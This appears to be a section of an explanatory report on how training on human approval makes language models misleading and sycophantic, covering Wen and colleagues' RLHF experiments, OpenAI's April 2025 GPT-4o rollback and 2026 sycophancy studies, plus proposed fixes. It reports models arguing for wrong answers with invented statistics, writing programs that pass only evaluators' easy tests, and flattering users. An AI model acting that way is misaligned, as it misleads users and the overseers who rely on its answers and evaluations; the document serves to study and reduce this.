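Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to write misleading replies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading answers without such an instruction. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two preference models as rewards, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

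Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the arguments, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of a model they were checking. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
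|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct, so a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were steadily improving. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

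Evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments consistently supported one side with invented statistics or selected quotations. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

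The most obvious objection is that evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full, and ten minutes for a program. They would surely have caught more errors with more time, but the limits were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Evaluators also put in slightly more effort on the programs written after RLHF. Three minutes is probably more than many people spend on an Arena vote.

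Giving raters more time may not be enough either. The task-specific reward was based on judgments from people with no time limit, yet it produced the largest rise in wrong judgments. The fault may lie in how the preference model imitated those people rather than in the people themselves.

A second objection is that the reward in the programming task encouraged shortcuts because it was based on only two easy tests. Wen and colleagues reply that this reward correlated with evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63). The reward is therefore a fair approximation of hurried human checking, but not of the much larger sets of tests that a careful developer could use.

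The models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment doesn't establish that they were dishonest. A model can learn to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers without treating those answers as false. Showing dishonesty would require evidence of what the models answer when they have no incentive to mislead, as in MASK.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI described in unusual detail how training on approval went wrong in one of its products. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

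In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

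The new version had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

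The users' approval may have been genuine, as may the approval of the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick and of the sycophantic advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Users give a thumbs-up based on how they feel about one reply, before they can know whether the advice was good.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other changes. OpenAI also suspected that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

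The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction.

### Sycophancy and factual errors in 2026

Sycophancy is still common. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers collected replies from 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the considerations for and against the user's position. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and on average each one agreed with users and flattered them. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

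This measure can't separate warranted support from flattery, since someone with a good plan should hear more reasons for it than against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accounted for this when they tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on almost 3,300 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. On average, it was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

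Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the users and profiles were invented. It also means the way a company deploys a chatbot can make it more sycophantic without further training.

Progress looks better on at least one well-known kind of factual error, invented references. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses have changed. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never cited nonexistent works. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including sycophancy.

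That conflicts with the finding of no trend, possibly because the two studies measured different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of training, separately tests whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. A model could easily improve on one test and get worse on another. A chatbot could also avoid inventing references and still tell someone that they were right to lose their temper.

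### Better rewards and better-informed raters

When a program can check an answer, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues did this on both of their tasks, rewarding the model only if it chose the right answer or its program passed the full set of tests. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than after training on imitated approval. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether the program worked. In the reading task, however, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the final choice.

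The quality of the check matters a great deal. The reward that made programs more misleading was also an automatic check, but it used only two easy tests instead of the 34 that a problem had on average. No program can check whether a message to someone in mourning was kind, or whether a person should apologise to a friend.

For factual questions that a program can't check, developers could have someone verify the claims in each answer before raters choose. In the raisin example, raising the share of raters who notice the error from 10% to 30% cuts false answers after training from 60% to 2%. Fact-checking could therefore greatly reduce false answers even if it misses some errors.

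Sharma and colleagues tested an idealised version of this by having a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and letting different preference models pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model picked a reply that failed to correct the user about 75% of the time. A hypothetical preference model that always favoured the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction. The Claude 2 preference model picked fewer sycophantic replies when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation.

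Hiring more raters is less promising if most of them miss the same error. In the raisin example, 54.5% of individual raters choose the false answer. If five raters vote independently and the majority decides, the false answer wins 58% of the time.

Raters might do better with help from another model that points out possible errors, writes tests for a program or argues the opposite side. Wen and colleagues list several such methods, but note that few studies have tried them on errors as subtle and misleading as those in their experiment. They did test a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

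Developers can also change which comparisons they use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often the users in a dataset are wrong, and giving more weight to cases that call for a correction. Their evidence suggests that Arena votes about morals and relationships need this most. Separate tests for sycophancy, like those OpenAI promised, would show whether the change worked, as long as developers didn't also train the model to pass them.
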